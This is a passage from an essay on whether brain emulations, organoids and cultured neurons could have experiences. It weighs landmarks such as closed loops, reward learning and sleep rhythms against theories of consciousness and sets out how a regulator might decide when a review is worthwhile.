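Electrical recordings favour the opposite answer. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied ten awake children before and after the operation. They measured how steeply signal strength falls from low to high frequencies, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious states fairly well in other patients. The connected side had values typical of waking, but the isolated side had values typical of deep sleep, with large slow waves, and this pattern could last for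 years. Colombo and colleagues, who include all three proponents of the idea of islands, conclude provisionally that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because people sometimes report dreams when woken from deep sleep.

This result cannot show that experience needs a body, however, because the operation cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus as well as the body. Losing their arousing signals could by itself explain the slow waves. Unlike any patient's disconnected hemisphere, a simulated cortex can run in a waking state without those signals. A bodiless emulation might therefore be more likely to become an island of awareness than these children's disconnected hemispheres.

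An emulation's history also matters. Some defenders of embodiment may accept that an adult brain can have experiences in isolation if it developed in a body. Organoids and networks generated from statistics have no such past. But an emulation made from a scan of an adult mouse copies circuits that spent months guiding a real mouse, so its lack of a body is less reassuring.

Closed loops without experience are just as common. If a pin pricks the foot of someone whose spinal cord is completely severed, the leg may still pull away, although the person feels nothing. That reflex is a closed loop through the body and the world, and so is the setup that lets neurons in a dish play the video game Pong. Treating a closed loop as a sign of experience therefore gives false alarms in simple systems and misses conscious people who are dreaming or paralysed, which makes it not much better than a neuron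 count.

### Something to suffer from

A loop may still matter a great deal to an emulation that already has experiences. A mouse emulation with no world never encounters a cat or a hot surface. Connecting it to a virtual maze with electric shocks could leave the probability of sentience, p, unchanged while greatly increasing the harm from a miss, M.

Suppose that the probability of sentience is 1 in 1,000 and that a false alarm does one unit of harm. Under the inequality from the opening section, a review is worthwhile only if a miss would do more than 999 units of harm. If running the emulation without a world could do 200 units of harm, a review is not worthwhile. If adding the maze raises the possible harm to 2,000 units, it is. A review would also be worthwhile if the possible harm stayed at 200 units but the loop raised the probability of sentience to 1 in 100, because the threshold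 would fall to 99 units. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator can decide to review a dangerous virtual world without first settling whether experience requires a body.

It is doubtful that connecting an emulation to a body and a world produces experience, but the evidence that it could increase harm is better. Animals capable of suffering can almost certainly suffer from injury, hunger and threats, and an accurate emulation would copy the circuits that respond to them. The Doom project is a crude example. Its fly is very unlikely to feel anything, but the software already turns damage in the game into a signal to particular cells in the emulated brain. A team could use the same design with a much more accurate emulation of a much larger brain.

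Leaving an emulation without a body is not necessarily kinder. An animal in pain can pull away, lick the wound or hide, but an emulation without a body cannot. If a fault activated its pain circuits, it could do nothing to stop them. Long isolation might also be distressing, as it is for people and other social animals. A quiet virtual world with food and shelter could be the safest place to run some emulations.

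A review of a planned connection should therefore examine how the world will affect the emulation. The team should list the events that will stimulate neurons involved in pain, fear or hunger in the original animal, and explain why the experiment needs each event, whether the emulation can escape it, and what will end the run. Eon's fly had to taste sugar and feel dust to show feeding and grooming, but a team that only wants to test steering has no reason to connect the pain neurons to anything.

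## Does learning from reward mark the start of experience?

A fly that gets an electric shock while smelling an odour will avoid that odour for hours afterwards. Eon's virtual fly can't learn such associations, because its synapses never change. This kind of learning looks like a promising landmark. An animal that changes its behaviour after a good or bad outcome seems to care about outcomes, and a system that cares about outcomes might be able to suffer.

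### How a reward changes a brain

Suppose a fly smells an odour and then finds a drop of sugar. Let V be the reward that the fly expects after the odour, and r the reward it gets. The *prediction error*, δ, is the difference, and the fly corrects its expectation by a fraction α of that error:

δ = r − V

V → V + α × δ

If the sugar is worth 10, α is 0.5 and the fly expects nothing at first, three trials go like this:

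| Trial | Expected reward (V) | Actual reward (r) | Prediction error (δ) | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The fly learns less each time because the sugar surprises it less. If the odour then comes without sugar, the prediction error δ is −8.75, and the expectation falls by half. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this kind in 1972. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly, hardly reacted when a signal had announced the juice, and fell quiet when expected juice didn't come.

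In flies, this kind of learning takes place mainly in the mushroom body. An odour activates a small share of the Kenyon cells there, which pass signals to output neurons. Some output neurons promote approach and others avoidance. Dopamine that arrives while an odour's Kenyon cells are active weakens their synapses onto nearby output neurons. Hige and colleagues measured this weakening in living flies in 2015. Punishment sends dopamine to the synapses that drive approach, so the odour loses its appeal. Reward mostly sends dopamine to the synapses that drive avoidance, weakening them instead.

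The dopamine neurons also receive feedback from the output neurons, whose activity reflects what the fly has already learned. In 2021 Bennett and colleagues showed in a model that this feedback could supply the subtraction in the formula. The evidence that living flies compute a full prediction error is weaker than it is for monkeys.

### Fly emulations that learn

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues. Only 18,674 connections, all from Kenyon cells to output neurons, could change. On each training trial, a connection onto an approach neuron changed by

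Δw = −η × e × d × w₀

where w₀ is its original strength, e is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, and η is 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fires 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, the connection loses 2.5% of its original strength.

The model has no pain sensors, so Asis punished it by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly. After 30 pairings with one odour, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to an unpunished odour changed little. The effect almost vanished when Asis switched off the learning rule or made it use the activity of randomly chosen Kenyon cells. The trained brain then learned to avoid a second odour about 85% as strongly as an untrained brain would, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first.

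The learning was also reversible under a version of the rule in which dopamine strengthens a synapse if the dopamine arrives before the odour. A simulated body walked towards an odour at 2.1 millimetres per second, slowed to about 0.2 after punishment, and returned to nearly full speed after retraining. It went through this cycle four times.

Asis got these results only after reversing the effect of 44 neurons and multiplying the signals into the Kenyon cells by eight. Without these changes, the model could not distinguish odours. The punishment was the same on every trial, however well the odour already predicted it, so the model learned without computing a prediction error. The model did not learn from reward. Sugar did not activate any of its 307 reward-related dopamine neurons.

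A change in behaviour after training can also be misleading. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a model of 172,433 neurons in a simulated fly body and ran it 20 times with different random inputs. Before training, the fly reached the source of an odour in every run. After six training episodes that paired the odour with a punishment signal, it never did. But it avoided the odour just as thoroughly after training with the signal alone. About two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fired constantly, so the signal weakened their synapses whether or not an odour was present.

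The team then weakened one class of synapse in the smell pathway, so that few Kenyon cells fired without an odour. After this change, the punishment signal alone had no effect, and the fly reached the source in all 20 runs. The fly avoided the source only after training with the odour present. Someone who had seen only the first result might have mistaken general damage for a memory.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested a mushroom body model over many possible values for quantities that the connectome does not record. In the range that brain imaging of flies supports, the model with the real wiring learned poorly. A team that adjusts its model until it learns may therefore make it less like the living fly.

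Adding plasticity does not take a large laboratory. Asis, an independent researcher, did the work without funding, and he lists four public software projects that have also added learning to fly connectomes.

### Neurons that play Pong

Living neurons can change in response to feedback even without dopamine. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which layers of cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells were grown on chips covered in electrodes. Each culture contained about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position in a simplified game of Pong, and the culture's activity in other areas moved the paddle up or down.

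There is no obvious way to reward a dish of neurons, so the team relied on the theory that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, the neurons should change in ways that make misses rarer.

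The team compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15 across 399 sessions. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved, and by the end their rallies were longer on average than those of every control group. The advantage was less consistent on other measures. Human cultures played worse than the cell-free chips at first. By the end, they had significantly more rallies of over three hits than the simulations, but not significantly more than the other controls.

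A second experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Cultures improved during a session if they received the usual stimulation, but not if the team replaced it with silence or let the ball keep bouncing after a miss. Performance did not improve from day to day over three days of testing.

Kagan and colleagues wrote in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 authors, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that the cells showed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a modest technical sense, and suggested that future papers include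 glossaries.

The critics had the better case, because most readers take sentience to mean the ability to feel, and the experiment didn't test for that. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word "sentience" partly because some scientists use it for mere responsiveness. A regulator that adopted the DishBrain definition would have to treat almost any adaptive machine as sentient.

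### Organoids that balance a pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave mouse organoids the harder task of keeping a virtual pole upright on a moving cart. Stimulation signaled which way the pole was leaning, and the firing of two chosen neurons pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If an organoid's average over the last five attempts was worse than its average over the last 20, it received a burst of training pulses.

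The team tested 16 organoids and counted a 15-minute session as proficient if its best attempts beat a strict benchmark based on random control. Organoids reached the benchmark in 2.3% of sessions without training pulses, 4.4% with pulses to randomly chosen neurons, and 22.8% when a learning algorithm chose the neurons. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives a headline figure of 46%. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem*, that rate comes from organoids that received the algorithm's training continuously, so it is not directly comparable with the other three.

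After 45 minutes of rest, performance fell back to where it had started. The organoid changed in response to the pulses, but some of the learning also took place outside the tissue, because the algorithm kept track of which pulses had helped before.

Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, has since worked with Honda on cultures that follow a simulated odour. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, tried about 1,300 ways of exchanging signals with the neurons and found 12 that consistently produced learning. Those 12 did better than a standard machine-learning program given the same amount of practice. They could be due to luck, because a test that wrongly detects learning 1% of the time would pass about 13 of 1,300 settings even if no culture had learned anything. The result therefore depends on whether the 12 work again in new cultures.

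Robbins and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled plastic, improved at Pong. Few people would think the gel felt anything. Improvement through feedback is therefore too common to mark the start of experience, so a useful landmark would have to involve a more demanding kind of learning.

### Unlimited associative learning

The best candidate is *unlimited associative learning*, proposed by the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines it as the ability to form a practically limitless number of associations and to learn a practically limitless number of actions through reinforcement. Suppose a scene has 20 features, each present or absent. An animal that learns about each feature separately can store 20 values, while one that learns about combinations can distinguish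 more than a million scenes.

The table turns four main components into tests for a fly emulation.

| Component | Test | Why a simple learner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Reward odour A and odour B separately, but never the mixture | It adds the two values and expects even more from the mixture |
| Second-order conditioning | Punish A, then present B followed by A with no punishment, and test B | No punishment ever followed B |
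| Gaps between cue and reward | End the odour several seconds before the sugar arrives | The odour's activity has faded by then |
| Revaluation | Teach the fly that an odour predicts sugar, make the sugar unpleasant in separate trials, and test the odour | It stored that the odour was good, but not which reward to expect |

Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal needs several other abilities to learn like this. It has to combine the features of a scene into a whole and remember that whole after the scene has gone. It also has to pay attention to some things over others, judge what is good or bad for it, and distinguish its own movements from changes in the world. It has to make all this information available to the systems that control learning and action. Many scientists regard these abilities as typical of even the simplest consciousness, and an animal that has all of them is plausibly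 conscious.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) call this kind of learning a *transition marker*, a sign that evolution has passed from non-conscious to conscious life. The learning need not produce the experience. Like the primitive streak, it is a proxy for something harder to observe.

Simple conditioning doesn't count because it needs hardly any of these abilities. If a single cue always comes just before a single outcome, a change in a few synapses can link them.

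The argument's weak point is its reliance on evolution. *How to Live in the Moment* argues that support for theories about what consciousness does should come mainly from experiments on people and other animals. There is some experimental evidence on learning across a gap between cue and outcome. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a sound before blowing a puff of air at their eyes. When the sound lasted until the puff, people learned to blink in time whether or not they noticed the connection, but when at least half a second of silence separated the two, only those who noticed it learned. In 2009 Bekinschtein and colleagues found that some patients with a diagnosis of vegetative state could learn across such a gap, while volunteers under anaesthesia could not. Later experiments have not always found such a clear division, and the evidence for the other components is weaker.

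### How an emulation would do

No one has run the whole battery of tests on any current fly emulation. The model by Minnick and colleagues would fail the second-order test, because the experimenters supply the punishment signal and an odour cannot trigger it. Asis's model would probably fail when the gap lasts several seconds, because he says it still lacks activity that outlasts a stimulus. The revaluation test could not be run on it in the form above, because sugar does not activate its reward neurons.

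Real flies do better. In separate experiments, they have learned across gaps, learned through second-order conditioning and, according to Durrieu and colleagues in 2020, learned to treat mixtures as distinct from their parts. A tester should therefore compare an emulation with the animal it copies and expect both to struggle with the same problems. An emulation that learned much better than a fly would be suspicious, because someone might have added a learning program that flies lack.

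The tester should repeat each test with plasticity switched off, and again with the reward or punishment unconnected to the cue. These controls matter as much as the tests and would have caught the false memory in the brain-and-nerve-cord model. The team should also finalize the emulation's settings before seeing the tests, or it may tune the emulation until it passes.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, connect this form of learning to bodily needs whose priority changes, as when a thirsty animal ignores food. An emulation could learn every association in the table, and so get a perfect score, without hunger, thirst or any other needs of its own.

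### Learning without experience

Spinal cords can learn without the brain. James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats, so that signals from the hind legs could not reach the brain, and gave one leg a shock whenever it hung down. The rats soon held the leg up for longer. Other rats received the same shocks regardless of leg position and did not learn this. An isolated cord might feel something, but few scientists believe it does. Defenders of unlimited associative learning don't need to claim that it does, because a cord that learns to hold up one leg shows none of the flexibility in the table.

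The evidence from people with intact brains is less clear. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Ginsburg and Jablonka, cites experiments in which people seemed to learn to fear pictures they had not consciously seen. In 2008 Pessiglione and colleagues reported a similar result with money. They flashed symbols that indicated whether a gamble would win or lose, but too briefly for people to recognise them. Over many trials, people's choices became slightly better than chance.

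Other researchers doubt these results. In 2021 Skora and colleagues ran several versions of the money experiment and found that people learned only when they could see the symbols. In a 2020 review, Mertens and Engelhard concluded that the evidence for unconscious fear learning was weak, largely because many experiments had not properly checked what people noticed. If they are right, learning from reward tracks awareness in people better than the spinal cord experiments suggest. But this may only reflect how human brains usually learn, and software could work differently.

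Short programs are the hardest counterexample to answer. The two lines of code at the start of this section learn from reward, and a somewhat longer program could pass the whole battery of tests. It would store a value for each combination of cues, treat a cue's learned value as a reward, keep a list of recent cues, and record which reward follows each cue separately from what that reward is worth. A competent programmer could write this in an afternoon, and hardly anyone would think the result was conscious.

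Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that their marker is meant for living animals. In animals, the ability to learn in this way presumably evolved together with the other abilities on their list, while a programmer can give software this ability without the others. This defends their theory well, but it means that a score on a learning test is little evidence of whether software in general has experience.

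An emulation falls between an animal and an ordinary program. Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument applies fairly well if the emulation's learning comes from copied circuits, because the other abilities may well have been copied too, but it does not apply if the team has written a separate learning module. Birch recommends discounting any sign of sentience that a designer may have aimed for, and a team could easily design an emulation to pass learning tests. Repeating the tests with shuffled wiring would show how much the copied circuits contribute to the learning.

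A rule based on learning could also miss an emulation that has experiences. Pain can begin within a fraction of a second, before any lasting change in the synapses. If a team copied an adult mouse's brain accurately but froze the synapses in the emulation, it would keep what the mouse had learned and might feel pain normally. It is more useful to ask whether the copied circuits would learn if the team unfroze the synapses.

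### Penalties and welfare

Learning from reward is more directly relevant to an emulation's welfare than the other landmarks are. A penalty signal makes the system less likely to repeat whatever led to it, so it gives some hint of what might be good or bad for the emulation, which a neuron count or a brain rhythm does not. If anything in the code corresponds to suffering, the penalty signal is an obvious place to look for it.

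But the numbers in a program are a poor guide to feeling. Suppose a programmer scores sugar as 10, nothing as 0 and a shock as −10, and then adds 10 to every score. The shock is now 0, and no outcome has a negative score. Once the expectations have also risen by 10, the prediction errors are the same as before:

(r + 10) − (V + 10) = r − V

As long as the program cannot end a run early, it will make the same choices under either scoring, so it can hardly be suffering under one and merely missing a reward under the other. Prediction error is also a poor measure of pain. It can be negative just because an expected drop of sugar doesn't arrive, and it is zero for a fully expected shock, although a burn still hurts a person who sees it coming.

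An emulation's signals are better evidence than the sign of a number, because they correspond to something in an animal. Asis chose the 12 dopamine neurons because activating them in living flies works as punishment, teaching the flies to avoid an odour that accompanies it. If flies can suffer, activity in those neurons is plausibly connected with something unpleasant, whatever the programmer calls it. By contrast, the random stimulation in DishBrain made the cultures play differently, but nobody knows whether any animal would mind it.

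In the inequality from the opening section, a penalty signal mainly increases M, the harm from a miss. It hardly affects p, the probability of sentience, because trivial programs have penalties too. A reviewer could ask for the total duration of simulated punishment. Asis's main experiment used 30 punishments of 0.3 seconds in each of five runs, for a total of 45 seconds. Training 99 shuffled networks the same way for comparison would bring the total to 75 minutes. That much punishment is very unlikely to matter for the current fly model, but it could matter a great deal for an accurate mouse emulation. Where possible, a team should use rewards instead, or the weakest penalty that still produces learning.

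### Finding plasticity in the code

Plasticity is one of the easiest landmarks to check, and any two reviewers should get the same answer. A program with plasticity must contain an instruction that changes synaptic strengths during a run, and a reviewer can look for it. In Asis's model, setting η to zero removes the learning. A reviewer who does not trust the code can save every synaptic strength before and after a run and compare them.

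The reviewer would then need to find out what the changes do. Some plasticity rules don't depend on reward, such as those that strengthen a synapse whenever the two neurons it connects fire together, or that keep a neuron's average activity steady. Learning from reward also needs a signal that depends on outcomes, so the reviewer should trace what controls the changes and identify who or what supplies that signal.

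Comparing files can miss some learning. In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on many related tasks and then froze its connections. It could still learn from reward in a new task, because its ongoing activity stored information about which choices had led to reward. An emulation of a mammal's brain might do the same, so a reviewer should also test whether the emulation's behaviour adapts to rewards while its synapses stay fixed.

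## How far do theories of consciousness agree about these landmarks?

Under some theories of consciousness, learning from reward makes experience more likely, while under others it is almost irrelevant. Theories disagree in the same way about the other landmarks. Researchers have already met this problem with organoids, which cannot report or show what they feel. In *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked out what an organoid would need to be conscious under each of three theories. They did not try to decide which theory is right, and none is generally accepted.

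### What five theories require

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* (IIT) identifies experience with a physical system's power to affect its own states as a single whole. Φ (phi) measures this power and is zero if dividing the system into parts would lose nothing.

According to *global workspace theory*, specialised processes in the brain compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and the workspace broadcasts it to other processes, such as those for memory, speech and action.

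In *recurrent processing theory*, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, consciousness requires feedback. Visual information becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information never reaches the rest of the brain.

According to *higher-order theories*, seeing red is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as seeing red, so a system that perceived a great deal but represented none of its own states would have no experience.

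*Midbrain theories*, such as Merker's, place a basic form of experience in the upper brainstem and do not require a cortex.

The table applies these theories to the five landmarks. "Count" means having many neurons. "Activity" means a complex, widespread response to a pulse; rhythms alone are not enough, because they are so easy to produce. A favourable landmark makes experience more likely but is not necessary for it. Most entries are inferences from the theorists' views about brains, and the entries do not address whether software can have experiences at all.

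| Theory | Count | Activity | Sleep–wake cycle | Closed loop | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Irrelevant: a few units can be enough, though more may allow richer experience | Favourable: a complex response suggests integration, but silent neurons contribute too | Irrelevant | Irrelevant: only effects within the system matter | Irrelevant |
| Global workspace | Favourable: a workspace needs several specialised processes | Required: a broadcast has to spread widely | Irrelevant | Favourable: the senses supply something to broadcast, but so can memory | Favourable: a broadcast helps with flexible learning, but simple conditioning can do without one |
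| Recurrent processing | Irrelevant: a small loop might be enough | Favourable: feedback makes responses more complex, but it may be purely local | Irrelevant | Favourable: the theory concerns perception, but dreams may involve feedback too | Irrelevant: feedback may help synapses change, but experience can come first |
| Higher-order | Favourable: representing one's own states may take a large network | Favourable: it shows that areas affect one another, but not what they represent | Irrelevant | Irrelevant: the system has to represent its own states, not act on the world | Irrelevant in most versions: in one, a brain has to learn to represent its own states |
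| Midbrain | Irrelevant: a small brain may do the same job | Irrelevant if measured in the cortex | Favourable: it is evidence that the arousal circuits work | Favourable: the midbrain guides a moving body, but paralysed people still feel | Favourable: feelings help animals learn, but pain can come before any learning |

Every landmark is favourable or required under at least one theory and irrelevant under at least one other. Only one of the 25 entries is a requirement. The theories mostly require a certain kind of organisation, and the landmarks are at best indirect signs of it.

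Two of the theories may allow consciousness in very small systems. Owen and colleagues point out that under IIT, a single light sensor could have a minimal experience, and even a kidney organoid would be conscious if it had the right causal structure. A global workspace might need only several units, so they ask proponents of global workspace theory how many specialised processes a broadcast has to reach.

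A workspace would be easier to look for in an emulation than in an organoid. Neuroscientists identify a specialised area by what it does for the whole person, as when they link Broca's area to speech, and an organoid does nothing comparable. But they know a good deal about what the areas of a mouse's brain do, so an inspector of a mouse emulation could stimulate the copied visual areas and check whether the signal reaches the copied areas for memory and movement.

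Adding more theories would increase the disagreement. Owen and colleagues also consider the temporal circuit hypothesis, which holds that consciousness requires the brain to alternate between a network concerned with the self and one concerned with the surroundings. This hypothesis comes close to requiring a closed loop. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that most leading theories allow for conscious organoids, except for a temporal theory that requires input from the body and its surroundings.

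One response to disagreement between theories is to use several at once. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises a report in which 19 researchers drew up indicators of consciousness from leading theories and checked AI systems against them. Inspectors could do the same for emulations and give more weight to features that several theories favour. But the researchers assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If that is false, an emulation could have every feature on the list without being conscious.

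### Can software have experiences?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* distinguishes three positions. Computational functionalists hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness needs a living system. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) hold that it depends on a physical structure that is neither computational nor especially biological.

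To calculate Φ, a researcher lists a system's physical units, works out how they affect one another, and looks for the division into parts that makes the least difference. Suppose three units form a ring, so that A affects B, B affects C and C affects A. Any division breaks a link that the ring depends on. If the units form a chain instead, C doesn't affect A or B. Blocking influence from C to the others then changes nothing, so the chain as a whole has a Φ of zero.

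Two systems can behave in exactly the same way but differ in Φ, the measure of integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three networks of three units that turn the same inputs into the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. One forms a single whole, while another, whose connections run only forward, splits into two smaller systems with very little integrated information.

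Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this reasoning to computers. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes their example, in which a simple programmable computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system of four gates. Although the computer does everything the four gates do, it has no integrated information as a whole, while the four gates form a single whole that has some. A few of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, do have a little, and they would have the same amount whatever the computer was simulating.

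Φ measures effects between physical things. In a brain, one neuron acts directly on the next. In a conventional computer, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and the same processor circuits update one neuron after another. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, suspect that such a machine would break up into many tiny systems, because each of its components connects to only a few others. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

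*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a challenge from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks why researchers applying integrated information theory don't find consciousness in an ordinary computer, given that they must examine every possible subsystem and keep those with the highest Φ. The 117-gate example suggests that they might find some, but that it would belong to a clock or a register and be unrelated to the emulated brain.

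The result for the small computer follows from IIT's definitions. The claim about real computers is a prediction that nobody can check, because the number of possible divisions grows too quickly with the size of the system to calculate Φ for a modern chip. IIT is also disputed. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues pointed out that, over a limited time, a network without feedback can give the same responses as any network with feedback. IIT implies that only the one with feedback could be conscious, yet no experiment based on behaviour or reports could tell them apart. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or outside science. Its defenders reply that they test it on people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then extend it to other systems.

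The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different reason for doubt. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Engineers design software to run identically on different machines, but a brain has no clean division between its program and its material. Some of a neuron's spikes may help keep the cell alive by protecting it from a build-up of damaging chemicals, as well as carrying signals. Seth does not claim to have disproved functionalism, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

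Functionalists reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. For example, a simulated calculator really adds, even though simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. The comparison with a star therefore works only if experience is more like rain than addition, which is the point in dispute. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the relevant structure it lacks.

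Kanai and Ma do not think every simulation would qualify. A giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs could behave just like a person without having any of a person's internal mechanisms. On their account, the states that matter must be real distinctions within the machine, not labels an observer has chosen, and changing one must have the effects that the corresponding change would have in the brain. They do not claim that any present computer meets these conditions.

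### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the best-known argument for functionalism, surgeons replace a neuron in a conscious person's brain with a silicon device that gives the same output for every input. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person's behavior doesn't change. The surgeons repeat this until no neurons remain. If silicon cannot support experience, the person's experience must either have vanished at one particular replacement or faded while the person kept insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers, who developed this version in 1995, finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

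Seth collects several replies. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if experience depends on living cells, it would fade, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that such devices are possible. Rosa Cao cites nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. If the devices cannot match real neurons, the person's behaviour may change along with the experience, which would leave no puzzle to explain.

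This story also stops short of an emulation, because the surgeons finish with a silicon brain whose devices act directly on one another, as the neurons did. Proponents of IIT can accept that this brain is conscious, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explicitly allows for it. To produce a software emulation, the surgeons would have to go on to move the devices' work bit by bit onto one conventional computer. IIT implies that experience would then shrink and disappear while the person went on talking normally. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses variations of the story to criticise this part of the theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

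This result is awkward for IIT but does not refute it, since its proponents already accept that behaviour and experience do not always go together. Functionalists face an awkward case too. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, recounts Block's example of a hundred billion people who each play the part of one neuron and signal to one another by radio. If experience depends only on organisation, the crowd as a whole could have an experience, which most people find very hard to believe. Both cases are so unlike ordinary life that intuitions about them deserve little weight.

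*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts from early 2025. Their median estimate of the chance that a computer system could in principle have experiences was 90%, and they rated brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take the idea seriously. Experts disagree widely about AI. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious.

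### What each view implies for a gate

| View | Emulation on a conventional computer | Emulation on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Biological naturalism | No gate needed | No gate needed unless the hardware is also like a living thing |
| Integrated information theory | No gate needed | Gate needed if the physical connections resemble the brain's |
| Computational functionalism | Gate needed as for the animal, if the copy is accurate enough | The same |

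If IIT is right, the landmark to watch for is a change of hardware. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that a neuromorphic computer, one built from neuron-like parts, could be conscious on this theory. The same emulation might therefore have experiences on such a machine but none in an ordinary data centre. A regulator could not rely on the word "neuromorphic", because many chips sold under that name use one circuit to update hundreds of simulated neurons in turn. Inactive units also count under IIT, so a suitable machine might have experiences before any of its units fire.

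Functionalism would justify the widest oversight of emulations, but not stricter rules for a fly emulation than for a fly. Birch wants precautions for organoids to be consistent with those for animals, and the same reasoning applies to emulations. A country that lets laboratories experiment freely on flies would need a special reason, such as the number of copies, to restrict a fly emulation.

### How much a landmark should change the estimate

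A regulator that is unsure which view is right can still estimate p, the probability of sentience. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it puts the chance that software can have experiences at 40%, and the chance that a particular emulation has the right organisation at 5%. Multiplying these gives 2%. This is the *prior*, the estimate before anyone checks for a landmark. Bayes' theorem gives the new estimate once the landmark has appeared:

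new p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the share of sentient systems that have the landmark, and b is the share of non-sentient systems that have it. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical emulations like this one, of which 20 are sentient.

| Landmark | Sentient emulations with it | Other emulations with it | New p if it is present | New p if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 90%, b = 60%) | 18 of 20 | 588 of 980 | 3% | 0.5% |
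| Strong (a = 90%, b = 5%) | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% | 0.2% |

Both landmarks appear in nearly all sentient emulations, but the strong one is much more informative because it is rare in non-sentient ones. If failing to review a sentient emulation is 19 times as bad as reviewing a non-sentient one, a review is worthwhile when the probability of sentience is above 5%. Only the strong landmark would then justify a review.

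Nobody knows the real values of a and b for emulations, because nobody can say which emulations are sentient. Rhythms are probably a weaker landmark than the weak one in the table. In people, the perturbational complexity index is nearly as strong as the table's strong landmark, but no comparable evidence exists for software.

If an emulation had five weak landmarks and they were independent, the estimate would rise from 2% to about 13%. But they are unlikely to be independent in a copied brain, because a team that copies a mouse's circuits accurately may get the sleep–wake cycle, the complex responses and the learning all at once. The second and third would then add little evidence to the first.

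The landmarks also cannot settle whether software can have experiences, because an accurate emulation should show them either way. In this example, even a perfect set of landmarks could only make the regulator certain that the emulation has the right organisation, so the estimate could not rise above 40%.

### Does a copied feature count as evidence?

Suppose a programmer adds a timer that puts an emulation to sleep every night. It will sleep whether or not it is sentient, so a and b are both 100%, and the estimate stays at 2%.

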